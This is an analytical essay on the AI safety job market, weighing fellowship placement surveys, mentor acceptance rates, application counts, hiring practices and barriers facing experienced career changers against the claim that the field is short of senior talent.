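MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, which it acknowledges came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. More seriously, the table shows between 83% and 100% of every cohort working at AI safety organizations, but the text gives the share as "50–80%+". For one group of 18 alumni, the table shows 94% at a safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. Unless the categories overlap almost completely, someone made a coding error, and the survey can't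 be used to estimate placement.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, instead of relying on voluntary responses. Clay found that around 80% were still in AI safety, but warned that this was only a rough indication. Clay used AI tools to extract some of the data and judged by eye what counted as AI safety work. The profiles included current participants, who could raise the share if Clay counted them as working in the field.

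Clay's figures on repeated fellowships are probably more reliable, since counting them takes less judgment. About 11% of the fellows did another fellowship afterward (7% for MATS and 20% for ERA). A second fellowship may be a sensible way to spend another three months learning, but it can also mean that the first one did not lead to a job. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni have gone.

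Anthropic has the clearest outcome data because it both trains fellows and hires them. More than 35% of its past fellows later joined the company to work full-time on safety. According to Rumage, between 25% and 50% of fellows received an offer, depending on the cohort. These rates are not a good guide to what happens to fellows elsewhere, because Anthropic can hire and pay this many people.

All these results describe people who finished when the programs were much smaller. If the field has 3,000 researchers, in line with Topaz and colleagues' "few thousand", and 80% of 2,000 new fellows want to join it, it would have to grow by more than half in one year to employ them all. That might happen, given how fast some teams are growing, but the placement rate of the 2022 and 2023 cohorts is no evidence that it will.

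### Why MATS turns away most would-be mentors

MATS expected to accept 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022. This is some evidence against a claim MATS has done much to spread, that a shortage of supervisors keeps juniors out.

For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows. That was nearly three times the roughly 80 fellows MATS expected to have room for.

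The program's capacity is part of the explanation, since each fellow needs a stipend, computing power, housing and office space. When Kidd described MATS as well funded, it was still raising money to expand from 100 to 120 fellows per round and add a third round. A shortage of willing mentors did not limit its size, at least during that period.

Quality is another possible reason. MATS asks experts with a range of views which research directions are most promising, and uses their answers to choose mentors and decide how many fellows each one gets. Some of the rejected mentors may have been too inexperienced to supervise anyone, while others may have been good supervisors whose research the experts considered less important. MATS has not said how many fell into each group.

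Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, for 10 to 12 weeks. MATS research managers also meet most fellows weekly to help them plan their work and get past obstacles. MATS pays the stipend, so the mentor gets a research assistant at no cost to the mentor's employer. Someone with a spare hour or two a week could be happy to mentor on these terms but unable to lead a team of six. SPAR presents mentoring as a way to gain experience managing research, which suggests that some mentors have little of it.

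The surplus of mentors is good evidence against the broad claim that nobody has time to supervise newcomers, but much weaker evidence against a shortage of team leads, who have to supervise several people for years. It also suggests that fellowships could train more juniors with more money, without first finding more senior researchers, although those juniors would still need managers once hired.

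MATS could clear up much of the uncertainty by reporting how many of the mentors it rejected would have been accepted if places were unlimited. If MATS would have accepted most of them, the field would have a reserve of part-time supervisors that employers might use, for example by letting senior researchers at other organizations advise their new staff. If it would have accepted only a few, the 27% would mainly show that many people want to mentor before they are ready.

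## Hiring rounds for paid jobs

Hiring rounds show more directly than fellowships whether employers can find the people they want. If the usual claim about AI safety is right, employers advertising for a junior researcher should reject many people who could do the job, while those advertising for a team lead should find few or none.

Figures for this comparison are hard to find. METR lists the steps in its hiring process, which can include take-home work tests and an in-person trial, but not how many people reach each one. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tells applicants that it uses their data to gather hiring statistics for future planning. It hires at several pay levels, so those statistics could show whether good candidates are rarer at higher levels. A government answer in Parliament, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, gives the number of researchers at the institute's predecessor,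 the Frontier AI Taskforce (14 at the time), but not how many had applied.

Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* advertised a 2025 hiring round for senior people only, because leadership capacity had become "an increasingly important constraint". The funder does not seem to have published the number of applicants, which would be especially useful because it also hires people straight out of university.

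Some figures for junior roles come from disappointed applicants. One of them writes in *On failing to get EA jobs* that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, told candidates it could take only 20 people out of 600. That is about 3%, roughly the same as for Pivotal's fellowship, though the places may have been internships.

A hiring manager at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, wrote in 2023 that there were "way more good applicants than positions". The manager's account, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, says organizations had enough choice to hire only people who would contribute almost immediately. MATS's interviewees later attributed the same preference to a lack of supervisors. The manager had conducted 70 to 100 interviews that year and so had a good view of the candidates, but did not distinguish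 junior jobs from senior ones.

### More than 1,500 applications for ten jobs

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving extended the application deadline for a round to hire ten or more grantmakers and generalists because too few people had applied. It later told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500 applications, according to an email that a reader posted under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The reader concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary.

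The two statements are compatible. Many of the applications may have arrived during the extra week, and the funder may have been worried specifically about a lack of good applications. A staff member explained under the same post that the funder hires only people who meet a fixed standard, as far as it can tell from a limited assessment. Several readers thought it should lower the standard.

Ten hires from 1,500 applications would be a hiring rate of 0.7%. Coefficient Giving let people apply to all five teams through a single process, so the number of applications is, unusually, probably close to the number of people who applied. But the round covered biosecurity as well as AI and was open to all levels of seniority, and nobody outside the funder can tell how many applicants were experienced managers.

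The email listed what had helped candidates stand out: earlier involvement in AI safety, biosecurity or a similar field, a good project proposal, and a strong performance on a short assignment. It did not list years of work experience. Julian Hazell, whose remark about six or more years of experience had puzzled Scott Alexander, clarified in the comments that grantmakers need not be senior, but still considers senior people "much more of a bottleneck".

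The funder has released more detail about a 2018 hiring round for generalist research analysts, held when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser writes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. The funder invited 17 people to a three-month paid trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus a fifth person whose work tests were so good that the funder waived the trial. It therefore had at least 20 strong-looking applicants for each hire.

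Muehlhauser attributed the small number of hires to the funder's weak ability to assess and use the people available. The funder had not defined the work clearly, lacked training materials, and usually needed about two months of the trial to judge whether someone suited the job. He suspected that several of the rejected candidates could have excelled there. The jobs were probably junior, given how much training they required, and part of the trial was about farm animal welfare. Even so, this is one of the clearest accounts from an employer of turning away capable people because it couldn't train them.

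The round also shows how a job opening can attract many applications and still miss suitable people. Muehlhauser thought that 26% of the 58 people who did best on the work tests might not have applied without personal encouragement. He thought the same of three of the five people hired. Senior people may need even more persuading, since most already have good jobs.

By 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff were describing a much thinner pool of candidates for more specialized work. In the funder's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session about that autumn's hiring round, a staff member recalled earlier rounds in which the team would have hired nobody without the top one to three candidates. By then, the technical AI safety team had received 53 applications for all its jobs, and the governance team about twice as many, although many people wait until the deadline to apply. The staff member guessed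 that the funder's standards had been somewhat too high, and added that its salaries could not compete with AI companies' salaries.

### 670 applications for one job

The best-known recent figures come from interviews in 2026 with experienced job seekers and people who hire for AI safety organizations. One organization reported 670 applications for a single special projects job. A hiring manager said they routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately.

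Nothing indicates that both figures came from the same employer, so dividing 20 by 670 would be a mistake. It is also unclear how senior the jobs were, because a special projects job might suit a recent graduate or a chief executive's deputy.

"Qualified to advance" also means ready for the next stage, and some people who reach it turn out to be unsuitable. Another organization in the same interviews found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background excelled. The hiring manager's 20 may therefore include people who couldn't do the job and leave out others who could. Probably not all 20 were "qualified" in the sense used by the staff of Kairos and Constellation, who required mission alignment and knowledge of the field and counted zero to five qualified applicants for many non-research jobs.

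In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) describes applying for about 25 jobs connected to effective altruism. Most attracted 300 to 400 applicants, but one at Open Philanthropy attracted more than 1,200. A commenter replied that at least 800 of those 1,200 applications were nonsense or involved very little effort. In the same discussion, an 80,000 Hours employee said five hiring rounds had attracted 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants, and recalled a record of around 500 for an adviser's job.

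Someone from an organization that helps people find work in animal advocacy used a different measure of hiring difficulty, the share of jobs that employers reposted, which AI safety organizations could copy. The organization published about 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024. It considered about 380 of them high-impact, including those that required skills employers had described as scarce. Employers reposted 18% of the high-impact jobs and 2.5% of the rest. The difference suggests that employers who complained about a shortage did have more trouble hiring, however many applications they received.

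### One employer's hiring rate, calculated three ways

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events and supports local groups for the effective altruism movement, has published unusually complete recruitment data. The data cover jobs such as events generalist and executive assistant between January 2021 and April 2022, so they are poor evidence about AI safety hiring today. But they are detailed enough for readers to check the calculations.

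CEA ran full hiring rounds for seven jobs and invited expressions of interest in five others that it was not actively trying to fill. The full rounds attracted an average of 54 applications per job, and the other jobs attracted an average of 53. CEA made seven hires, all from the full rounds. One round produced two hires and another produced none. CEA gave the hiring rate as 2.4%, but a reader noticed that this left out the round without a hire and calculated a rate of 1.85%. CEA agreed that the lower figure was more useful.

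| Jobs included | Applications | Hires | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six full rounds that ended with a hire | About 290 | 7 | 2.4% |
| All seven full rounds | About 378 | 7 | 1.85% |
| Full rounds and expressions of interest | About 643 | 7 | 1.1% |

By subtraction, the one job CEA couldn't fill attracted more than 80 applications, well above the average. Leaving out rounds that end without a hire makes it look easier to get hired.

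CEA's search for a product manager shows that the number of applications can have little to do with their quality. CEA received 52 applications, held screening interviews with 28 people, gave 20 a trial task, interviewed seven again, gave two a work trial and hired one. When it later advertised a similar job, the posting appeared on job boards outside the movement and drew 113 applications. If CEA hired one person from the second round, its hiring rate would fall from 1.9% to 0.9%. But a CEA employee wrote that the standard had not changed, and that the person hired in the first round would have been a top candidate in the second.

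None of the finalists in the first round had ever held the title of product manager, and neither had the two leading candidates in the second. The same employee often approached people who seemed suitable, but they declined to apply. Well-connected acquaintances would not pass on the advertisement because they thought the product managers they knew would not be interested. CEA therefore had plenty of applicants but almost none with experience of the job, as the claim about AI safety would predict. One reader suggested that the salary might be the reason.

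Another reader pointed out that everyone CEA offered a job in the full rounds had accepted. This suggests that they had few attractive alternatives in the movement, since strong candidates with several offers would sometimes have turned CEA down. CEA's employee thought instead that its applicants were more dedicated than most. It would be useful to know acceptance rates by level in AI safety. If people often refuse offers to lead a team but almost never refuse junior jobs, employers are probably competing much harder for senior people.

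### Applications are not people

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work in a field with 50 open jobs, and each sends ten applications. Each job gets 200 applications, but there are only 20 job seekers per job. If everyone starts sending 20 applications, each job will get 400, and employers may conclude that competition has doubled, although there are still 20 people per job.

Hiring rates can also understate the share of applicants who find work. A commenter on the CEA data imagined 50 people with the same skill applying for the same five jobs. Each employer hires 2% of its applicants, but 10% of the people find work. The commenter proposed asking people in the movement whether they want a job there but don't have one, which would measure the surplus directly.

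Some people apply for many jobs. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes 20 application processes without an offer, and a commenter on Ball's post had applied for almost 50 positions at 30 organizations. If everyone applied for 25 jobs, as Ball did, 350 applications per job would mean one job for every 14 people. Most people probably apply for fewer, which would mean more people per job. But someone who applies for 25 jobs is counted 25 times in employers' totals, so people who apply for many jobs make up a much larger share of applications than of people.

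The 80,000 Hours employee used a similar argument to question whether most jobs attract hundreds of candidates from the movement. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs at the time, and the employee estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists. For each job to attract 300 of them, each person would have to send 21 to 43 applications. So either most applicants come from outside the movement or many jobs attract far fewer people than the ones Ball applied for.

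The number of applications per person matters most when comparing junior and senior jobs. Suppose there are 20 people per job at both levels. If junior candidates apply for ten jobs each, a junior job gets 200 applications. If senior candidates, who are mostly employed already, apply for only two each, a senior job gets 40. An employer would see five times as many junior applicants even though the surplus of people was the same at both levels. Employers could correct for this by pooling their applicant lists and removing duplicates, which is easier for the few organizations that already share candidates.

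### The wider labor market

Hundreds of applications per job are now normal in much of the economy. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, analyzed more than 109 million applications for 247,000 jobs, using data from the recruiting-software company Ashby. Employers received 121 applications per hire in the first quarter of 2021, 319 at the peak in late 2024, and 291 at the latest count in early 2026. The peak was 2.6 times the early 2021 figure, and the latest count was 2.4 times. The rise looks like a tripling in Axios (2026) because it repeated Perry's rounded figure of "roughly 100" for early 2021.

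Other hiring software companies found increases of different sizes. BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026) reports that applicants per posting about doubled in four years, and HR Dive (2026) cites data from the company Employ showing an increase of nearly a quarter in one year. Ashby (2026) found that applications per hire had doubled since 2021 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Metaview calculated both the average and the median number of applications per job, and the two were very different.

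| Data | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Applications per hire | 121 (early 2021) | 291 (early 2026) |
| BambooHR | Applicants per posting | About 46 (2021) | 95 (2025) |
| Employ | Average applications per job | 207 (2024) | 258 (2025) |
| Metaview | Average applications per job | 181 (jobs opened in 2025) | 181 (jobs opened in 2026) |
| Metaview | Median applications per job | 26 (jobs opened in 2025) | 45 (jobs opened in 2026) |

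At a little over twice Perry's latest average, 670 applications is high but not extraordinary. Metaview's average is higher than its median because a few jobs attract enormous numbers of applications, while half get a few dozen or fewer. The same may be true in AI safety, where people are more likely to talk about a job with 670 applications than one with 30.

Having many promising candidates is normal too. In Perry's data, employers interview 17.6 applicants for every technical hire and 11.7 for every business hire. If each round was for one job, the AI safety manager who saw at least 20 people per round worth advancing was in much the same position as an ordinary technology company.

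Although applications have risen, the median time from opening a job to making the first hire has been steady since spring 2023, at 56 days for business jobs and 76 for technical ones. Employers now interview about 4% of applicants, down from 7% or 8% in 2021.

An organization's hiring rate is comparable with the wider market's only if both are counted from the same stage. CEA used earlier Ashby data to compare its product manager round with those of technology companies, and concluded that it hired 2% of applicants while the companies hired 4%. But the Ashby figures began with a stage called "screen". If this was a screening interview, the matching figure for CEA is one hire from 28 people, or 3.6%, and the difference almost disappears. Perry's later data make this reading more likely, because they show 121 applications per hire, a rate of only 0.8%.

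### AI-written applications

An application used to be a reasonable sign of interest because it took time. A commenter on Ball's post suggested applying whenever the chance of an offer, multiplied by the value of the offer, is greater than the value of the time spent applying. Suppose an offer is worth $20,000 to someone who values an hour at $20. A four-hour application takes $80 of their time, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an offer is at least 0.4%. If AI cuts the time to three minutes, worth $1, the minimum chance falls to 0.005%. The same person can now sensibly apply for many more jobs, including ones they have almost no hope of getting.

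AI also makes applications a less reliable sign of ability. In the 2026 interviews, hiring staff described résumés that matched the job description too precisely to be authentic. One recruiter spoke to applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their résumés. An employer that judges candidates by their written applications may count such people as qualified and overestimate the surplus. Or it may become suspicious of every polished application and reject good candidates, then report that hardly anyone suitable applied.

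It is unclear how much of the increase AI has caused. Perry relies on what recruiting teams told Ashby, which sells tools for detecting fraudulent applications and for reviewing applications with AI. Metaview considers AI an obvious possible cause but has no data on how people wrote their applications, and the employers in its data change from year to year. Layoffs, a lack of other jobs and easier online forms could also lead people to apply more often.

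In *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, the AI Security Institute allows applicants to get help from AI if everything they write is true and based on their own experience. The institute may also use AI to summarize applications and decide which to prioritize. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, staff at AI safety fellowships are usually skeptical of letting AI review résumés, though some use it to reject obvious mismatches.

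Work tests used to give a better count of capable candidates than résumés, but AI can now complete many of these tests. The 58 people who did best on Open Philanthropy's 2018 tests took them remotely, but no AI model at the time could have written a convincing grant evaluation. A similar count today could include people who had a model do the work. In-person trials like METR's are harder to fake, but employers can run them for only a few finalists, so the trials can't show how many of the other applicants could have done the job.

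## Recruiters' reports and experienced candidates who are not hired

Many experienced people apply to AI safety organizations for months, get no offer and never learn why, which is surprising if these organizations are short of senior people. Some applicants may lack something the jobs require. But if employers are turning down people who could do the work, they are causing part of the shortage.

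The most detailed evidence comes from two linked interview studies published in 2026, which also produced the figure of 670 applications for one job. Both interviewers were trying to move into AI safety themselves. One had run operations at architecture and IT consulting firms, and the other had held leadership jobs in data consulting and taught computer science. They studied generalists such as operations heads, program managers and research managers, so their results have little bearing on research directors or engineers.

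### Two studies by career changers

For the first study, the interviewers approached about 20 organizations, and 12 answered. By publication, they had held seven interviews, including a follow-up with one person, and received one written reply. Their findings therefore come from about seven people, too few to show how common any problem is. Most of the seven were senior staff at field-building and governance organizations.

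The second study drew on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to enter the field, and with seven leaders or talent practitioners. Most of the professionals came through outreach that followed the first article, which was about failing talent pipelines, so someone who had found a job quickly would have had less reason to respond. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found work from those still looking, so not all 18 were rejected candidates.

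The two interviewers began with the idea that the field needed specialized fellowships for generalists, and they planned to build a solution themselves. Both had received support from High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers, and one had also received it from Consultants for Impact, a similar group. They disclosed all this, avoided asking about solutions in the interviews, and invited readers to contradict them.

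### Signs of a senior gap

Several people in the first study described a shortage of senior candidates. Motivated juniors seemed plentiful, but few candidates had judgment developed over years of work in operations, management, communications or policy, or knew how companies and government agencies work. One said their colleagues in AI safety were much younger on average than those in any other sector they had worked in.

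At one organization, people without an operations background ran operations, and others had to correct their work. At another, which was six years old, a newcomer found no record of how it had made past decisions and had to ask a chain of former employees. Such problems would occur if senior operators were scarce, but also if founders never tried to hire them.

A talent matcher who introduces candidates to many employers said that about half of the roles they match in a year are operations-related jobs in AI safety. This is better evidence of demand than one employer's complaint, but weaker evidence of scarcity, because a successful match means somebody filled the job.

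The leader of a small, established research organization said finding operations staff was not among its main challenges. The organization had recently solved an operations problem by hiring someone who had been recommended. The interviewers think a shortage could exist across the field while organizations with good networks barely notice it. If so, a new organization with few contacts would have the most trouble hiring, even if it offered the same job at the same salary.

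### Fifteen years of experience and no offer

The professionals in the second study averaged 15 years of experience, and some had more than 30. They came from fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had attempted. Seven felt they could no longer sustain the effort, and five had turned to independent projects instead.

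One experienced candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than the candidate would expect for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, but the final interviewer was not familiar with that work.

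Such a slow process probably hurts senior hiring more than junior hiring. A recent graduate with no other offer may wait eight months, but an experienced manager is more likely to have alternatives. If the best senior candidates drop out, the employer sees only those who remain and may conclude that there are hardly any good ones.

Some accounts are weaker evidence about senior jobs than they first appear. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes six months of preparation that included unpaid design work for two organizations. Advisers repeatedly said that the field needed these skills, but by June Marais had promising leads and no contract. A reader replied that if demand for generalists were huge, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job. This is a fair objection to the claim that the field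 needs "generalists" of every kind, but the field could still be short of operations heads, since that shortage would not create jobs for web designers.

### Are there enough experienced people?

At least three things could explain why employers report a shortage of experienced people while experienced candidates report rejections. Too few experienced people may want the jobs. Many may want them, but too few may also have the necessary context and mission alignment. Or employers may fail to recognize suitable applicants.

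Career-advice groups have the best evidence on whether experienced people are interested in AI safety work. Successif's *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* draws on more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. High Impact Professionals' directory for employers listed more than 4,500 professionals by the end of 2025, though it covers every cause that effective altruists support. If only a tenth of them could do generalist work in AI safety, that would be 450 people. One of the two interviewers searched four sources of job advertisements for five weeks in 2025 and found 25 suitable generalist jobs in the field.

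The shortage described in the first study surprised the organizer of a career bootcamp. The bootcamp attracted many accomplished professionals, often generalists interested in AI safety, and the organizer asked for introductions to the employers who could not find such people. A general lack of interest among experienced people therefore seems unlikely, though a specialty such as lobbying could still have a shortage.

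It is harder to tell how many of these people get jobs. According to High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for HIP’s Impact Accelerator Program*, 79 of 359 participants in the program's first seven rounds (22%) had moved into high-impact careers. The figure covers all causes and includes people who founded charities or started companies to donate the profits. The group later stopped counting a few career changes that had not materialized. Successif gives no placement rate, but its examples show that at least some employers are willing to hire from unrelated fields. A school principal received an offer to become a research manager at an AI governance think tank, and a digital designer became a project director.

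A high placement rate would not show that employers were short of people. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) points out that a program adds to the field only if the participant would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Testing the second condition means asking employers. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where an organization used its headhunting service to hire someone the organization had not otherwise been considering.

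80,000 Hours' headhunting service has grown quickly. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reports 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter, and more than 40 placements since 2025. 80,000 Hours says in *Headhunting Associate / Specialist* (2026) that it has more requests than it can handle. This suggests that many employers want help finding candidates, but the figures do not separate senior jobs from junior ones.

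In another advertisement, 80,000 Hours estimates a one-in-six chance that the person an employer eventually hires is among the candidates it suggested. About half of the people hired were never in its database of more than 16,000 people, and for the highest-priority searches the share was nearly two thirds. Since about half of all hires were in the database but only a sixth were suggested, the headhunters apparently passed over two out of three eventual hires already in their records. 80,000 Hours says it sometimes knows too little about people's experience or strengths to see that they fit. An employer reading résumés from unfamiliar industries could easily make the same mistake.

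High Impact Professionals also collects the names of candidates whom employers liked but did not hire. According to *More Sharing of Top Candidates* (2025), more than 40 organizations had shared over 200 names, many of them finalists. Some had lost only because another candidate was even better. The list covers several cause areas, and its description does not separate senior candidates from junior ones.

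In a discussion of High Impact Professionals' funding request on Manifund, *Impact Accelerator Program*, a critic thought the program was training people for an overcrowded market. Nina Friedrich, of High Impact Professionals, replied that organizations struggle to find exceptional mid-career and senior people, and that the top candidate is often much stronger than the next. In the survey by Moss and Sleegers, however, the relative gap between first and second choices was no larger for senior jobs than for junior ones.

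### How long does it take to learn the field?

*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025) argues that many skilled applicants fail because they lack context, meaning familiarity with the field's organizations and their plans, its ideas about risk, its culture, and its history, including the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. It gives the example of a professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and could not understand being rejected in the first round, but who said "Oh, I get it now" after attending an effective altruism conference.

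Zurek's interviews with senior operations professionals suggest the same problem. Organizations usually want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors," as Zurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

A small recruitment experiment also reached experienced people who knew little about AI safety. In May 2026, a former Google employee used a LinkedIn post to urge laid-off technology workers to consider the field, and 27 people booked calls within a day. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* reports that about 11 calls had taken place by early June. The author had expected callers who were already convinced of the risks and needed help with next steps, but many needed an introduction to the field, and some thought it was mainly about preventing users from generating harmful content. Two callers seemed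 promising enough for active coaching. By July, a mid-career program lead had won a place in a residency and an operations candidate had reached the late stages of a hiring round, but the author's update listed no new hires.

Several people in the first study believed that newcomers can learn the necessary context in weeks. If they are right, a lack of context is a poor reason to reject an experienced manager. The study's best example was a senior professional with no AI safety experience who took a job building relationships with outside institutions, learned enough within weeks, and had a large effect on the organization. One participant argued that experienced outsiders can pick up the knowledge quickly and mainly lack connections to the field.

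Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought that some senior jobs require much longer preparation. In a comment on gergo's post, he gave the example of someone from quantitative finance or venture capital who wants to become a grantmaker. That person might have excellent skills but would need to know more than the main ideas and the names of organizations. They would also have to judge competing strategies for reducing risk and understand what other funders were doing.

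A reader of the first study who had run a small AI safety group also doubted the estimate that learning would take only weeks. People in the field hold very different views of the risks, and a newcomer who has read a short summary of each may wrongly believe they understand them. The reader thought learning so quickly would require a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides. So an organization short of supervisors may have trouble taking on experienced outsiders, not only juniors.

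Much of this disagreement arises because people have different jobs in mind. In gergo's view, context matters less for operations, communications and information security than for field-building, strategy and senior management. The chief operating officer role falls into both groups, which may be why employers disagree so much about what it requires.

People still disagree about research managers even when they have the same job in mind. One participant in the first study thought a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle. Another thought such a person could learn the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. Employers could test this by comparing how long outsiders and insiders take to work independently in the same job, but neither participant offered such a comparison.

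### Can employers judge outside experience?

Some of this evidence comes from employers, which matters because candidates often think their interviewers misjudged them. In the second study, three organizations said they had difficulty evaluating credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and which vocabulary they used. A talent matcher had received requests to screen for "taste" and "judgment" without a shared definition of either.

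Such questions can lead an organization to reject someone who cares about AI risk but has not yet learned how insiders talk about it, or to favor someone who has learned the language but does not share the concern. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, tries to avoid this by asking whether candidates take the risks seriously and understand the central ideas. He does not mind if they have never heard of "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it).

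Eight accounts also involved interviewers who were still learning to assess the work they were hiring for. Some of these interviewers were early in their careers or relied heavily on questions written by AI. An organization that has never had an experienced head of operations, for example, may have nobody who can assess candidates for that role.

Even experts misjudge people in their own specialty. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who revisited assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating changed by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, so many individual ratings moved by a point or more. Of the two strongest performers, one had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and the other "below average." Judging a career in an unfamiliar industry is probably harder.

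Age may play a part too. The gergo post predicts that hiring managers will often prefer a less experienced person with good context to an experienced one, partly because they expect older people to be harder to persuade. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the post, said he had often encountered bias against older people in effective altruism. Patrick Gruban of Successif, who had just turned 50, had not encountered it, though he had to learn how people in the community communicate. Neither account shows how often age decides who is hired.

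Employers may also be looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from people who organize effective altruism groups. A reader objected that environmental, labor and religious movements had decades of experience in field-building, and pointed to the Sierra Club, a US environmental organization with chapters in every state. Zurek had already told another reader that such people are hard to find because their job titles rarely mention field-building. A recruiter could solve that by searching for organizers instead, though the organizers would still have to learn about AI safety.

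### Jobs that nobody advertises

Experienced outsiders may never see the jobs that suit them best. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2025 that organizations in the effective altruism movement make more than 80% of senior hires without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior hires. By this estimate, if they hired equal numbers of senior and junior people, someone relying on job boards would see roughly four or more junior jobs for every senior one.

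Barnes gave an impression rather than a count, but the first study found the same preference. Four participants said they most often hired generalists through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. AIS Hiring Snapshot also warns that much senior hiring never appears in public postings.

Employers have practical reasons for this. Several participants in the first study had advertised generalist jobs and received few applications, while others had attracted applicants who knew little about the field. Open rounds also take a lot of time, and AI has made written applications less useful. Ben West, who hires generalists, described another difficulty in a comment on Marais's post. If he puts "senior" in a job title, talented young people may not apply, because many people take the word to mean years of experience. People he trusts will know what he means if he asks them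 to recommend a "highly skilled generalist," but he acknowledged that relying on them keeps him from hiring outside his circle.

Recruiters describe a similar market. Impact Ops, which recruits for AI safety organizations, writes in *Senior Recruitment Specialist* that the job involves a "thin, relationship-driven talent pool" in which most strong candidates are not looking for work. The pool could be small because few people have the right experience. But it would also look small if employers mainly hired people their acquaintances know, even if there were many good candidates elsewhere.

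### Is an empty job better than a wrong hire?

Seven of the 18 professionals in the second study thought that employers were too cautious, and there were accounts of organizations that explicitly preferred leaving a job unfilled to risking a wrong hire. Coefficient Giving's fixed hiring standard is a milder version of this preference. If other employers do the same, a senior job that stays open for months does not prove that no applicant could have done it.

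Small organizations have practical reasons to be cautious about experienced candidates who may not share their mission. They depend on a few funders, who may treat a dismissal or an unhappy employee as a sign of bad management. They can guide a junior hire who misunderstands the mission, but a senior one sets priorities for others and may spend months arguing with the founder about strategy. An employer could hire an experienced person who isn't aligned with the mission and keep them out of strategic decisions. The reader who had run a small AI safety group warned that this limits the person's chances of promotion and can cause tension, and that another organization might later hire them for a job they would do badly.

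Whether waiting makes sense depends on how much harm a wrong hire would do. Suppose a good head of operations is worth $20,000 a month to an organization after salary, and a bad one costs it $200,000, including the delay before a replacement starts. The organization can hire someone now with a 30% chance of a mistake, or search for eight more months and reduce the chance to 10%. The longer search avoids an expected loss of $40,000 but gives up a 70% chance of eight months' good work, worth $112,000. With these odds, waiting is worthwhile only if a bad hire would cost more than $560,000. A bad executive director could conceivably cost that much, but it is hard to believe that someone who runs events would.

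A reader who had worked in highly regulated financial and professional services said that employers in those industries largely accept wrong hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled jobs. They can do this because they have established ways to manage poor performance. A ten-person nonprofit may have none, and its founder may never have dismissed anyone.

Short contracts would let such an organization see an experienced person's work before offering a permanent job. Another commenter on the gergo post already connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years of experience to organizations that need help on particular policy projects. The lobbyists can contribute without joining the community, and both sides can move on if the arrangement doesn't work out.

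## Errors the sources share

Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done in the job, and this limits nearly all the evidence on talent in AI safety.

### How well do applications predict performance?

MATS has the best data on this in the field, because it can compare fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors gave them later. The figures for summer 2026 come from unsigned admissions analyses that cover five cohorts, going back to summer 2024. MATS produced the analyses to help plan how it would choose fellows for autumn 2026.

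Applicants to three of these cohorts took the same coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission fairly well, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70 to 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But among the people who got in, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings.

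MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the test with other application data, such as education. For the two later cohorts, these data include reviewers' scores for publications, research independence, technical ability and motivation.

| Cohort | AUC of the coding test for admission | Correlation of the test with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by all application data |
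|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% |

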